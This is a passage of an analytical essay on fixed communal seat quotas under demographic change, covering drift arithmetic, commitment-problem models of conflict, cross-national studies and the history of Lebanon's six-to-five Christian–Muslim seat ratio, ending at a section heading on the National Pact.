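# Fixed communal quotas and reserved seats under demographic change

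## What a fixed communal guarantee is and how to measure its drift

A fixed communal quota is a share of seats, offices or posts that a law or pact assigns to a named community and that does not change with the community's size. Such quotas often come out of settlements between peoples who live in the same state and distrust one another. The negotiators fix the share so that a later majority cannot simply vote it away.

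Suppose that two communities of equal size agree to split the seats of parliament in half. Forty years later one of them is a third of the population, because its families are smaller and more of its young people have left, but it still holds half the seats. Its members may regard that half as the condition on which they joined the state. Each member of the other community now has half the representation of a member of the first. Such arrangements may fall because of this gap or for other reasons, and nobody can tell which without first establishing exactly what the parties promised and how far the promised shares now differ from the population shares.

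Reynolds (2006), in *Electoral systems and the protection and participation of minorities*, found that electoral laws rarely provide for periodic review of a group's size and its number of seats. He cites Lebanon and Fiji as cases where fixed seat numbers did not match the population.

### The devices

Several different promises go under the name of "quota", and they respond differently when populations change.

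A reserved seat is a seat in a legislature set aside for a named community. *Explaining the Quality of Minority Representation Through Reserved Seat Design* notes that the law can limit who may stand for the seat, who may vote for it, or both. In India, only members of the Scheduled Castes (the former "untouchables") may stand in the constituencies reserved for them, but voters of every community there can vote. Restricting only the candidates is the more common pattern, according to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections.

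A communal roll is a separate voter list for one community, whose members elect their own representatives. Candidates on such a roll have no reason to seek votes from other communities, and the ACE Project cites this as a reason why most countries that tried communal rolls have dropped them, including India, Pakistan, Cyprus, Zimbabwe and, for its 2014 election, Fiji. New Zealand still has one, but Māori voters can choose the general roll instead. Specialists sometimes confuse communal rolls with laws that prescribe an ethnic or religious mix of winners. The ACE Project says Lebanese deputies are elected from communal rolls, while Reynolds puts Lebanon among the countries with a prescribed mix. Reynolds is right, because a Lebanese voter helps fill all the seats in the district, including those reserved for other sects.

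Constitutions can also allocate offices by community. Stojanović (2018), in *Political marginalization of "Others" in consociational regimes*, describes how Belgium's constitution splits the federal ministers evenly between Dutch and French speakers, and how Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves its presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Jews and Roma therefore cannot run, which the European Court of Human Rights ruled discriminatory in 2009. Unlike a block of seats, a single office cannot be divided proportionally, so when a community's share of the population changes, it either keeps the post, takes turns at it or loses it.

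A communal veto is the power of one community's representatives to block a decision that the majority supports. Belgium has an "alarm bell" procedure by which a language group in parliament can halt a bill that it thinks would gravely harm it. In Northern Ireland, Assembly members declare themselves unionist, nationalist or neither, and the votes of those who declare neither count for less on some key questions. Reynolds recounts that, because of this rule, three members of the non-sectarian Alliance Party re-registered as unionists in November 2001 so that David Trimble could become First Minister. A community that shrinks from half the population to a tenth keeps its full veto, provided that it still has enough representatives to invoke it.

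Quotas in the civil service and the army affect more families than quotas in parliament do, because a state has thousands of clerks but at most a few hundred deputies. South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province of Italy, divides public jobs among German, Italian and Ladin speakers according to the group people declare. Such a rule works slowly because the staff changes only as people retire. Quotas for soldiers and police also serve to determine who will be armed if the rest of the pact fails.

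Land that outsiders cannot buy differs from the other guarantees because population growth inside and outside the community can strain it at the same time. In Fiji, the law keeps most of the land with the iTaukei, the indigenous Fijians. The amount of land is fixed, so growth in the community leaves less land per person, and growth in the outside population means more people are excluded from it.

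### What holds a share in place

Entrenchment makes a law harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority. When a seat quota is entrenched, the extra seats it gives a community can be enough to block its repeal. Suppose the quota is in the constitution and amendments need two-thirds of the deputies, so any bloc with more than a third of the seats can defeat one. A community with a quarter of the population but, by quota, two-fifths of the seats can then block any change to the quota. Under proportional elections it would have about a quarter of the seats and could lose that vote.

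The alternative is to let shares follow election results. Arend Lijphart came to prefer this. He is the political scientist most closely associated with the theory of power-sharing, or consociation, meaning government in which the main communities all hold office by right or by agreement. In *Power-Sharing, Ethnic Agnosticism, and Political Pragmatism* (1993), he argued that constitution-writers should not name the groups in advance. Under proportional representation any group can organise a party, and its weight in parliament changes with the group's strength. He contrasted the rigid schemes of Lebanon in 1943 and Cyprus in 1960 with Malaysia's informal coalition of ethnic parties, which he thought had obviously worked much better. He may be right, but the three countries differ in much besides their quotas.

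Stojanović reports that Lijphart later conceded one real drawback to his preferred method, which is that it rules out giving a minority more seats than its votes earn. This is the central issue for a shrinking community, because it often bargained for a deliberate surplus of seats.

Writers on power-sharing usually distinguish a "corporate" model from a "liberal" one. Bochsler's *Quotas in a Liberal World* characterises the corporate model by fixed identities, ethnic quotas and group vetoes, while the liberal model relies on proportional representation and supermajorities. This division is slightly too coarse for studying drift, because the corporate model combines naming the groups with fixing their shares. South Tyrol names its three groups but lets their shares change with the count, and India names the Scheduled Castes but sets the number of their seats by population. Population can drift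 away from a group's share only where that share is fixed.

### The representation ratio, floors and ceilings

The representation ratio is a community's share of seats divided by its share of the population:

R = share of seats / share of population

Dividing a community's share of seats by its share of the population gives 1 when representation is proportional. A community with half the seats and a third of the people has a ratio of 1.5, and the remaining two-thirds of the people, with the other half of the seats, have a ratio of 0.75. Dividing 1.5 by 0.75 gives 2, so the first community has twice as many seats per person as the rest.

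Election researchers use a similar measure. Taagepera and Laakso (1980), in *Proportionality Profiles of West European Electoral Systems*, divided each party's share of seats by its share of votes and called the result the advantage ratio. They preferred a ratio to subtraction because the possible size of a difference depends on the size of the party, so one with 3% of the vote cannot fall ten points short. But the ratio's maximum depends on size too, and a group with half the population cannot exceed 2 even if it takes every seat. The ratio is also unstable for tiny groups. The Danish party in the German Reichstag went from one seat in 1878 to two in 1881 on essentially the same vote, and its ratio rose from 0.8 to 1.7.

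A fixed quota is a floor when it gives a group more seats than its numbers would, and a ceiling when it gives fewer. In the twentieth century, British colonial governments imposed ceilings on majorities. Reynolds lists India, Kenya, Nyasaland and Tanzania among the territories where most of the population had a minority of the legislative seats. A quota caps a group's representation only if the group cannot win other seats. New Zealand's reserved seats do not cap Māori representation, because Māori candidates also win general seats. The ACE Project reports that, since proportional elections began in 1996, twice as many have entered parliament that way as through the Māori roll.

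Ratios away from 1 are not unusual. In *The Composition of Descriptive Representation*, Gerring, Jerzak and Öncel used data on more than fifty thousand leaders in 156 countries and found no country that represents its social groups in rough proportion to their numbers. Ordinary elections can produce larger surpluses than many quotas. In Reynolds's figures, white South Africans were 14% of the population and held on average 29.3% of the seats in the first years of democracy, a ratio of about 2.1, under party-list elections with no reserved seats. A quota differs in that the surplus is written down and assigned to a named group, and the next election cannot remove it.

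The ratio of a group's seat share to its population share may not be 1 even when the quota is first agreed. Reynolds's rule of thumb is that the number of communal seats reflects both a group's numbers and its power to threaten majority interests. Dividing today's ratio by the ratio at the signing separates later drift from the generosity of the original agreement. If the seat share has not changed, the result is the old population share divided by the new one.

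### The arithmetic of drift

Demographic drift is the change in communities' population shares after a quota has been set. Let the first of two groups be a share x of the population and grow at rate a, while the other grows at rate b. After t years the first group has multiplied by exp(at) and the second by exp(bt). The first divided by the second is x/(1−x), the odds of the first group's share, so the odds change by the quotient of those two factors:

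x/(1−x) after t years = x/(1−x) at the start × exp((a−b)t)

Only the difference between the rates matters. Two groups that both double keep their shares, and so do two that both halve.

Suppose a group with 51% of the population grows at 1.5% a year while the other 49% grows at 2.5%. The group's odds start at 0.51/0.49, or 1.041. Over 40 years they change by a factor of exp(−0.01 × 40), or 0.670, which brings them to 0.698. That corresponds to a population share of 0.698/1.698, or 41.1%. If the group has a fixed quota of 50%, the ratio of its quota to its population share is then 50/41.1, or about 1.2.

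| Years since the pact | First group's share of population | Its ratio with 50% of seats | Other group's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 46.0% | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 41.1% | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 36.4% | 1.38 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 31.9% | 1.57 | 0.73 |

The quota begins as a very slight ceiling on the first group and becomes a floor after about four years, with no change to its text. The formula can also be used to find the growth gap that would produce a given shift. For a community to fall from half to a third in 40 years, as in the opening example, its odds must halve, which takes a growth gap of about 1.7 percentage points every year. Gaps of that size occur, but fertility alone seldom sustains one for so long. Emigration can change the odds faster. If a tenth of one community leaves in a single year, its odds drop by a tenth, as much as a one-point growth gap would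 reduce them in ten and a half years.

The choice between ratio and difference matters because the two can rank a small group and a large group in opposite order. A community that starts at 10% of the population, with a fixed 10% of the seats and the same one-point lag, falls to 6.9% of the population after 40 years. Its surplus is three percentage points of the seats, against nine for the large group, but its ratio is 1.44, against 1.22. A majority that cares about who governs will mind the nine points more. Whether it acts on that depends on its bargaining power, which neither measure includes.

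Real growth rates change over time, so an 80-year projection is mostly illustrative. With three or more communities, the formula still holds for any pair.

### Who gets counted

A community's share of the population depends on who is counted, and that choice can determine whether a fixed quota acts as a floor or a ceiling. In the following invented country, community A holds half the seats. Many residents from community B are not citizens, A has a large diaspora, and B is younger, so a smaller share of its people are old enough to vote.

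| Who is counted | A (thousands) | B (thousands) | A's share | A's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 400 | 600 | 40.0% | 1.25 |
| Resident citizens | 400 | 480 | 45.5% | 1.10 |
| Enrolled voters at home | 280 | 270 | 50.9% | 0.98 |
| Citizens at home and abroad | 600 | 520 | 53.6% | 0.93 |

Each of the four bases can be defended. Residents pay the taxes and obey the laws. The state belongs to its citizens, and some countries give seats to citizens who have emigrated. *The Politics of Group Representation* (Krook and O'Brien 2010) lists Cape Verde, France, Italy, Mozambique and Portugal among these countries. Enrolled voters are the easiest to count, but where people can choose whether to enrol on a communal roll, the roll measures political preference as well as ancestry. Politicians are likely to favour the base that suits their own community. New Zealand's Māori seats are a current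 example, because different ways of counting the same people give different ratios.

The effect is large in real data. In Reynolds's survey, Russian-speakers made up 30.3% of Estonia's population but held 4.7% of the seats, a ratio of 0.16. In Latvia the figures were 33.1% and 9.3%. He attributes this mainly to Russians' lack of voting rights, and much less to the electoral system. The shortfall would look far smaller if measured against enrolled voters. Without those two countries, his average for minorities under party-list elections changes from 0.6 points under-represented to 0.9 points over-represented.

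People who belong to none of the recognised communities, or refuse to say which they belong to, also complicate the measurement. Stojanović calls them "Others". If two communities each make up 45% of the population and split parliament evenly, each has a ratio of seat share to population share of 1.11, while the remaining 10% has a ratio of zero. If the census forces that 10% into the two communities in equal numbers, both ratios become 1 and the statistics no longer show that anyone is unrepresented.

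### Four cases

Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and New Zealand are useful to compare because their outcomes do not closely follow the amount of drift, and because together they cover every device described above. Lebanon changed its ratio of Christian to Muslim seats only at the end of a civil war. The Cypriot constitution broke down about three years after independence, too early for population change to have had much effect. In Fiji the balance between the communities shifted one way and later back, and there were coups during that period. New Zealand peacefully replaced a fixed number of Māori seats with a formula.

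These are only four countries, picked for their contrasts. Krook and O'Brien counted 37 countries with state-mandated quotas for minorities in national parliaments at the end of 2008, and arrangements that cause no conflict are studied less than those that end in a coup. Bird, in *Ethnic quotas and ethnic representation worldwide*, found in an initial survey that differences among ethnic quota schemes correspond more with the type of regime than with ethnic demography, so a quota's form and its fate may both owe much to the regime that adopted it. One well-documented counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that drift always breaks a fixed quota, but four chosen cases cannot show how often it does so or how much drift it takes.

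## Why a growing majority keeps or breaks an old bargain

As a community's share of the population grows, it gains a reason to complain about its fixed share of seats, but it can complain for decades without breaking the bargain. A community that agreed to half the seats when it had half the people made that promise as an equal, and must keep it as the stronger side once it has two-thirds of the people.

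Political scientists call this a commitment problem. One side would gain by making a binding promise today, but everyone can see that it will later have both the strength and a reason to break it, so the other side cannot rely on it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the idea to explain wars between states. Because fighting is costly, there should be some division of whatever is in dispute that both states prefer to war, and the lack of a world government does not by itself explain why they fail to agree on one. One of his explanations is that neither state can bind itself for the future. In his account, a declining state starts a preventive war against a rising one because the rising state cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger. If it could, its growth alone would not be a reason to attack.

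A state has courts and police, unlike the international system, but the government controls them, and a communal quota divides control of the government. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007) points out that constitutions therefore lack the outside enforcer that stands behind an ordinary contract. A constitution lasts as long as the people who could overturn it prefer to keep it, and they may stop preferring it when the benefits it distributes among groups change.

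### When the growing side keeps its word

Let s be the share of power that the bargain gives the growing side, p its chance of winning if it breaks the bargain, and c what the break would cost it. All three are on a scale where holding all the power is worth 1. The winner of a break takes everything and the loser gets nothing, so breaking is worth p − c on average. The growing side keeps the bargain as long as

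s ≥ p − c

Suppose the growing side's share under the bargain, s, is 0.45 and its loss from a break, c, is 0.15. When p, the share its strength could win before that loss, is 0.50, a break is worth 0.35, so the growing side does better to keep the bargain. When p reaches 0.60, the two are worth the same. Above that, the bargain fails unless somebody changes its terms. The growing side therefore accepts less than its strength could win, as long as the difference is no more than c.

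If p were the growing side's share of the population, it would be easy to calculate when the bargain would fail. A side that began at 49% and grew one percentage point a year faster than the other would pass the 60% limit after about 45 years. Raising c from 0.15 to 0.25 would move the limit to 70%, which the same side would take about 89 years to reach, so a modest change in the cost of a break can matter as much as decades of demographic change.

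Morelli and Rohner (2010) reach a similar condition in a model of civil war. They find that a war over the whole state is most likely when power-sharing does not match the parties' strength, whereas a mismatch over resources is always among the causes of a war of secession.

The condition's weakest assumption is that a community acts like one person who weighs costs for everybody. Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to a head of government's decision to overstep his or her limits. A leader who faces defeat or prison may care little about lost trade or dead conscripts, and for that leader c is close to zero.

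When p has risen to 0.70, the two sides could still settle. The growing side would accept any share above 0.55. If a fight would also reduce the protected group's payoff by 0.15, that group would rather leave the growing side as much as 0.85 than fight. Both sides would therefore do better with any share between 0.55 and 0.85 than with a break. Revising the quota should be easy, but often it is not, because of how the protected group sees the future.

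### When the protected group strikes first

On the other side of the same bargain, the protected group holds 0.55 of the power, and a fight would reduce its payoff by 0.15 too. The growing side's chance of winning is 0.45 in the first of two equal periods and 0.75 in the second. Whoever wins in the first period holds power in both.

| The protected group's choice | What follows | Worth to the protected group over both periods |
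|---|---|---|
| Strikes in the first period | It wins with a chance of 0.55 | 2 × 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.95 |
| Waits | The growing side breaks the bargain | 0.55 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| Waits | The sides revise the shares on the best terms it could get | 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95 |
| Waits | The growing side keeps its promise | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |

The protected group would most like the majority to keep its promise. But it does not believe the promise, because in the second period the majority would get 0.60 from breaking the bargain and only 0.45 from keeping it. A peaceful revision on the best possible terms is worth no more to the group than attacking, and on any worse terms it is worth less. The group therefore attacks before the majority has done it any harm.

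A longer future makes this worse. If the second period lasts three times as long as the first, a strike is worth 2.05. Waiting is worth at most 1.90, even if the growing side hands over all the power in the first period and then revises the shares on the most generous terms it would accept, so no concession today can make waiting better than striking.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism drives preventive wars, wars caused by a first-strike advantage, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. Disputes over reserved seats belong to the last type. A community that gives up the extra seats that let it block constitutional amendments also loses the power to block the next demand, so a refusal to yield even a few seats may look stubborn but can be rational.

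Fearon applied his argument to ethnic conflict in a 1998 essay, *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict*. His main case was the Serb minority in Croatia in 1991. The new Croatian government could not credibly promise to treat the Serbs well once it had built up its army and police, so the Serbs had reason to fight while it was still weak. The same logic applies when a majority gains power through population growth, though population growth did not cause the shift of power in Croatia.

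In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution could promise the poor higher spending, but the promise would not last once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote solved this by letting them enforce the promise themselves later. Reserved seats and vetoes serve a similar purpose for a community that expects to shrink. However, the vote becomes more powerful as the poor organise, whereas only the law protects a fixed block of seats once the community holding it has become weak.

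### What raises the cost of a break

A guarantor is an outside state or internal force that promises to uphold the arrangement if one side breaks it. A guarantor raises c if the growing side believes it will act. Elkins and colleagues warn that constitutions written under occupation may be less stable, because the occupier enforces them and eventually leaves. A guarantor allied to one community can also do harm, because its support may raise that community's chance of winning if it strikes first.

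Control of the army has the same double effect. If the protected group supplies most of the officers, p stays low however fast the other community grows, but those officers can also carry out a coup. In October 1993, soldiers from Burundi's army, which the Tutsi minority dominated, murdered the country's first elected Hutu president a few months after he took office. In Fiji in 1987, an almost entirely iTaukei army overthrew a government that depended mainly on Indo-Fijian votes. The growing side could not have prevented this kind of break through patience or good faith, because it did not control the army.

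Shared gains are a less visible deterrent to a break. If both communities live from the same port, tourist trade or foreign subsidy, a break costs the growing community part of its income, and c rises as the economy grows. Gains that one community could keep after a break, such as revenue from an oilfield in its own region, do not have this effect.

Resistance inside the majority can also stop a leader from breaking a bargain. Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In his model, a ruler who abuses one group can survive with the support of another, often by sharing the spoils. Rulers respect limits only when enough citizens from both groups would resist together, which requires them to agree on what counts as a violation. Elkins and colleagues argue that a written text helps citizens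 coordinate, because they can see from it when to act and can expect others to act too. Critics of fixed quotas tend to miss that quotas make violations easy to recognise. Everyone can see when a government has taken away one of thirty seats, but people can argue over whether it has broken a promise of "fair representation".

*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* offers a rival explanation, in which the administrators who must carry out a ruler's policies restrain the ruler more than citizens do. If that is right, a quota in the civil service may protect a community better than one in parliament, provided the community's clerks and judges can refuse an order.

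For all these reasons, p can move quite differently from population. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) found that rough terrain and foreign backing help insurgents, and that a small number of rebels can keep an insurgency going in the right conditions. *The State of the Field* (Toft, 2005) describes how the French Revolution made numbers decisive by creating mass armies, how heavy artillery and bombers made them less important, and how colonial and civil wars after 1945 made them more important again. Elections are the exception where a simple majority of votes gives control of the state and the army obeys whoever wins. A community's chance of taking power then jumps as it passes half the electorate, so gradual population change that had little effect for forty years can matter a great deal in the next five.

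### Fixed shares, moving shares and votes across communities

Scholars disagree about which institutions would keep both sides in the bargain. Lijphart argues for power-sharing because, where people vote by community, majority rule permanently shuts the smaller community out of office, leaving it with nothing to lose by abandoning the system. He therefore recommends joint government, proportional shares of office, self-rule for each group and a veto on vital matters.

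Donald Horowitz, an American lawyer and political scientist, has long argued that leaders who owe their seats only to their own community gain little from compromise and can lose to a rival who promises to concede nothing. In *A Democratic South Africa?* (1991) he proposed electoral rules that make politicians need votes from other communities. He preferred the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates and last-placed candidates drop out one by one until somebody has a majority.

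Suppose a hardliner from the majority has 40% of first preferences, a moderate from the majority 35%, and the minority's candidate 25%. The minority's candidate is eliminated, and if all of that candidate's voters ranked the moderate second, the moderate wins with 60%. The hardliner loses because minority voters preferred the moderate. In the terms used above, Horowitz wants to raise c for the leaders themselves.

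Lijphart objects that the minority in this example has influence but no representative of its own, and that few minorities would accept this after a conflict. He also notes that divided societies have rarely used the system. Demographic change could also remove the minority's influence. If the majority's voters keep splitting in the same proportion, the hardliner wins on the first count once the minority falls to about 6% of the district. If the majority unites behind one candidate, the minority's preferences have no effect on the result whenever it makes up less than 50%. Vote-seeking may protect a shrinking community for a long time, but only while its votes are worth seeking.

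Horowitz has an equally good objection to Lijphart. Majorities have little reason to agree to power-sharing unless they are weak or exhausted, and a minority that has won a veto will not give it up when conditions improve. His *Ethnic Power Sharing: Three Big Problems* (2014) describes the resulting paralysis, which follows directly from giving a minority enough votes to block change. Lijphart's answer is that the alternative was often war, but this explains why people sign such agreements better than it explains how they can later revise them.

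John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, who work within Lijphart's tradition, think that much of this criticism applies only to fixed shares. They prefer the liberal model of power-sharing, in which shares follow votes, to the corporate model, in which shares are fixed. Northern Ireland is their leading example. Its parties receive ministries in proportion to their seats, and when Sinn Féin, an Irish nationalist party, won the most seats in 2022, it became entitled to the post of First Minister without any change to the 1998 agreement. Michelle O'Neill took the post only in February 2024 because the largest unionist party, protesting against trade rules after Brexit, had refused for nearly two years to join a government. That party could still block a government even though the shares of posts had moved with the votes.

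Defenders of fixed shares reply that a community which expects to shrink will expect a proportional rule to reduce its power over time. The two-period example supports them in part. If the shares always follow strength, s equals p, and the growing side never gains by breaking the bargain. But the protected group then gets 0.55 in the first period and 0.25 in the second, a total of 0.80, which is less than the 0.95 it would get from a first strike. To deter that strike, the bargain must guarantee the group a minimum later share, increase its loss from striking, or both. A guarantor who raised that loss from 0.15 to 0.30 would make waiting only just as good as striking. McGarry and O'Leary have themselves criticised Lijphart for paying too little attention to outside powers, and by this calculation election-based shares need those powers at least as much as fixed ones do.

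### What the cross-national numbers show

The most direct test of the effects of population shifts is Monica Duffy Toft's *Ethnic Demographic Transitions and Civil War* (2007). It sorts 588 cases from 1945 to 1994 into nine types, by whether the majority and the minority were each growing, shrinking or static. Neither group's position changed in 471 cases, so most of the data contain no shift. The counts for the nine types add up to 633 rather than 588, and Toft does not explain the difference.

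She then ran logit regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of civil war, on 376 to 395 of the cases, with controls for income and in some models for how democratic the state was. Three of her results bear on quotas:

| Pattern or factor | Cases | Coefficient (standard error) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority shrinks, minority static | 29 | 1.69 (0.85) to 1.99 (0.84) | Odds of war about five to seven times higher |
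| Majority shrinks, minority grows | 40 | 0.15 (0.97) and −0.06 (1.03) | No detectable effect |
| Size of majority relative to minority | All | −0.03 to −0.04 (0.01) | War less likely the more one group outnumbers the other |

The second pattern is the closest to the textbook story of a declining group facing a rising one. A Wilson Center summary of her talk lists it among the dynamics that correlate with civil war, but the regression table neither supports that nor rules it out. With a standard error near 1, the true effect could lie anywhere from cutting the odds to a sixth to multiplying them by eight. In the pattern that does raise the risk, a falling majority faces a static minority. In terms of population shares, that normally means a third group is growing, so the pattern is hard to match with a two-community pact.

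The result on relative size may be more useful. If wars are more likely when groups are close in size, population change that takes a country through parity is more dangerous than change that takes it further from parity. Several of Toft's models also link faster change in either group to a higher risk of war, as the two-period example would predict. Her published article of the same year concluded that perceptions of power matter more than raw changes in numbers.

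Other studies look at who is shut out of power. *Ethno-Nationalist Dyads and Civil War*, by Cederman and colleagues, paired politically relevant ethnic groups excluded from government with the groups in power, worldwide from 1951 to 2005. Conflict was more likely the larger the excluded group was relative to those in power. *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (Wimmer, Cederman and Min 2009), which covers all independent states since 1945, found more rebellions where states exclude large parts of the population and more violent infighting where many rival elites share power. A fixed quota that leaves a growing community with too few seats but real offices avoids the danger of rebellion by an excluded group but is exposed to infighting among elites. Fearon and Laitin, by contrast, found that neither ethnic diversity nor broad grievances predict where civil wars start. The disagreement is partly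 about measurement, since a country can be very diverse without excluding anybody.

Elkins and colleagues studied how long constitutions last, using 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Half last no more than 18 years, and the risk of replacement peaks at around ten years and again at around thirty-five. Ease of amendment has one of the largest effects in their estimates. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Judicial review also makes constitutions last longer, while ethnic diversity shortens their lives.

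This seems to imply that negotiators should make quotas easy to change. But a quota that the majority can easily amend doesn't protect anyone from the majority, so the clause that helps the constitution survive may remove the smaller community's reason for signing. The measure of flexibility is also uncertain. The researchers estimated it from each constitution's formal amendment procedure, but Ginsburg and Melton later found, in a study of 790 constitutions, that such procedures had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amend (*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, 2015). Averages can also mislead about any one country. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) compares the rigid but long-lived United States constitution to a woman who lived to 122 on cigarettes, chocolate and port.

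A constitution's survival is also a poor measure of a quota's survival. By the 2007 study's definition, a constitution does not die when it is changed under its own amendment rules, so the agreement that ended Lebanon's civil war and altered its ratio of seats would not count as a death. A peaceful change to an electoral law would not count either.

None of these studies measures s, p or c. Toft's data record population shifts but not the share each group had been promised, and the constitutional data record texts but not which community was growing. To test whether drift breaks fixed quotas, a researcher would need a list of all such quotas, with the promised share and the population share for each year. Population shares are often missing where they matter. Toft points out that states in conflict cannot take a proper census, and that governments inflate, merge or suppress the figures for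 particular groups. Even with good data, cause and effect would be hard to separate. Discrimination and fear make people emigrate, so a failing bargain can produce the drift that later seems to explain its failure.

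## Lebanon's ratio from a census that was never repeated

Lebanon last took a census in 1932. In 1943 its politicians settled on six Christian deputies for every five Muslims, and they kept that ratio until the Taif Agreement of 1989 replaced it with equal shares. The population moved away from the ratio after 1943. Whether the ratio fitted the population in 1943, as is usually said, depends on who counted as Lebanese, which politicians had argued about for twenty years before setting the ratio.

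### A state that was only half Christian

Mount Lebanon, the core of the later state, was a self-governing Ottoman province. Its largest community was the Maronites, Catholics with their own church and patriarch, and it had a Druze minority, which Lebanese statistics class as Muslim. The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* gives the population in 1860 as 79% Christian. After the First World War, France ruled Lebanon and Syria under a mandate, and in September 1920 the French general Henri Gouraud added the coastal cities, the Bekaa plain and the south to Lebanon. Outside Beirut, most people in these areas were Sunni or Shia Muslims, so Christians made up only about half of the enlarged country.

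Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, describes several attempts to restore a clear Christian majority by changing the border. Around 1926 the French high commissioner, Henry de Jouvenel, proposed detaching Tripoli and the Bekaa, both mostly Muslim. The Maronite patriarch and others refused because they feared for the country's food supply and economic independence. Jouvenel then hurried through a constitution that shared power among the communities in proportion to their size, a rule he considered temporary. Émile Eddé, a Maronite who became president in 1936, twice revived the idea of redrawing the border and also proposed moving some of the Muslims out. These plans also failed, leaving the communities to dispute the count.

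### Who counted as Lebanese

By 1914 about a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had emigrated, mostly to the Americas, after its silk industry went into crisis. Most of the emigrants were Christians. In 1921 the French held a census to allocate seats in a new council. It counted 555,454 residents, of whom 50.8% were Christian and 47.7% Muslim, and 130,784 emigrants. As a compromise, officials included only the emigrants who paid taxes in Lebanon, about 40% of them, which raised the Christian share to 53.4%. Muslim leaders, who wanted union with Syria, called for a boycott of the census and rejected its results.

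Under the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, former Ottoman subjects took the nationality of the country where they habitually lived, and a French order of 30 August 1924 applied this rule to Lebanon. Emigrants had two years to apply for Lebanese nationality from abroad, and Christian leaders complained that many had missed the deadline.

Muslim politicians asked for the 1932 census, hoping it would lead to a more even division of power. The count was disorderly. Some Muslim leaders urged Shia and Druze to register as Sunnis, while others asked officials to record them as Syrians. Afterwards the Maronite patriarch complained that officials had registered Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese, and Muslim leaders made the same complaint about Armenian refugees.

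The official results listed emigrants separately, by whether they paid taxes and whether they had left before or after 30 August 1924. The Christian share of the population therefore varies widely depending on which emigrants are counted. The table uses the totals that Jaulin reprints. Its fifth column shows how many of 55 seats Christians would have had in proportion to their numbers, and the sixth shows their ratio of seats to population under the six-to-five rule.

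| Who counts as Lebanese in 1932 | Total | Christian | Muslim | Christian seats out of 55 | Christian ratio at six to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, without the Armenian churches | 761,404 | 47.9% | 50.8% | 27 | 1.14 |
| All residents | 793,396 | 50.0% | 48.7% | 28 | 1.09 |
| Residents and emigrants who left after August 1924 | 861,399 | 52.5% | 46.3% | 29 | 1.04 |
| The government's figures for sharing out public posts | 875,252 | 53.3% | 45.5% | 30 | 1.02 |
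| Residents and all registered emigrants | 1,048,383 | 58.5% | 40.4% | 33 | 0.93 |

The corresponding ratio for Muslims runs from 0.90 in the top row to 1.12 in the bottom row. The six-to-five split therefore gave Christians more seats than their share of the population warranted if only residents were counted, and fewer if all emigrants were included.

Kaïs Firro held that Christians would have been a minority if the census had left out the emigrants. Jaulin thinks Firro confused emigrants with residents who were temporarily absent, a separate group of 7,667. Counting this group, Christians exceeded half of all residents by only 248 people. Without it, they fall 135 short of half, though they still outnumber Muslims by about 9,500.

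The published figures show a Muslim majority among residents only if the 32,000 members of the Armenian churches are excluded. Excluding them as recent refugees means judging emigrants by residence and Armenians by some other test, because the nationality rule covered former Ottoman subjects living in Lebanon, whatever their origin. Some Muslims may also be missing from the count because they refused to register as Lebanese. Another 10,500 Muslims, 1.3% of the resident population, would have brought the two sides level. The question in the subtitle of Rania Maktabi's 1999 article on the census, "Who are the Lebanese?", matters more than any of the percentages. Jaulin disputes her claim that the census legislation let emigrants get round the nationality rules, but agrees that the treatment of emigrants shaped the result.

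If seats should be allotted by resident population, the quota gave Christians about two seats too many out of 55 from the start, and later births and emigration did not cause that part of the imbalance.

### How six to five came about

The 1932 census results did not settle the communal ratio at first. The high commissioner suspended the constitution, and President Charles Debbas then took two steps to draw Muslim leaders into Lebanese politics. He ruled that emigrants who had left before August 1924 could become Lebanese only if they returned permanently, and a 1934 election law included emigrants on the voter lists that determined each community's seats only if they paid taxes.

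In 1943 Ayoub Tabet, a Protestant whom the French had appointed as interim head of state, reversed this. He counted every emigrant who had applied for nationality, and gave Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22, compared with 22 and 20 in the previous chamber. By his count the seats were shared fairly, with about 22,700 people per Christian deputy and 23,500 per Muslim one. Opponents objected to his including 159,573 emigrant applicants, 88% of them Christian.

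Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election. The Egyptian prime minister, Mustafa Nahhas, and the French general Georges Catroux agreed on 29 seats to 24, which matches Tabet's figures without the emigrant applicants. Edward Spears, the British representative, then suggested 30 to 25, or six to five, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants. Tabet's "residents", who included people who had emigrated after 1924, were 54.1% Christian. Measured against them, the Christian ratio was 1.01. The negotiators had made the seats proportional to the population, but whom to count in that population was part of the deal. Jaulin concludes that politicians can adjust population figures to fit a political agreement, as well as adjust an agreement to fit the figures.

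### What the National Pact contained

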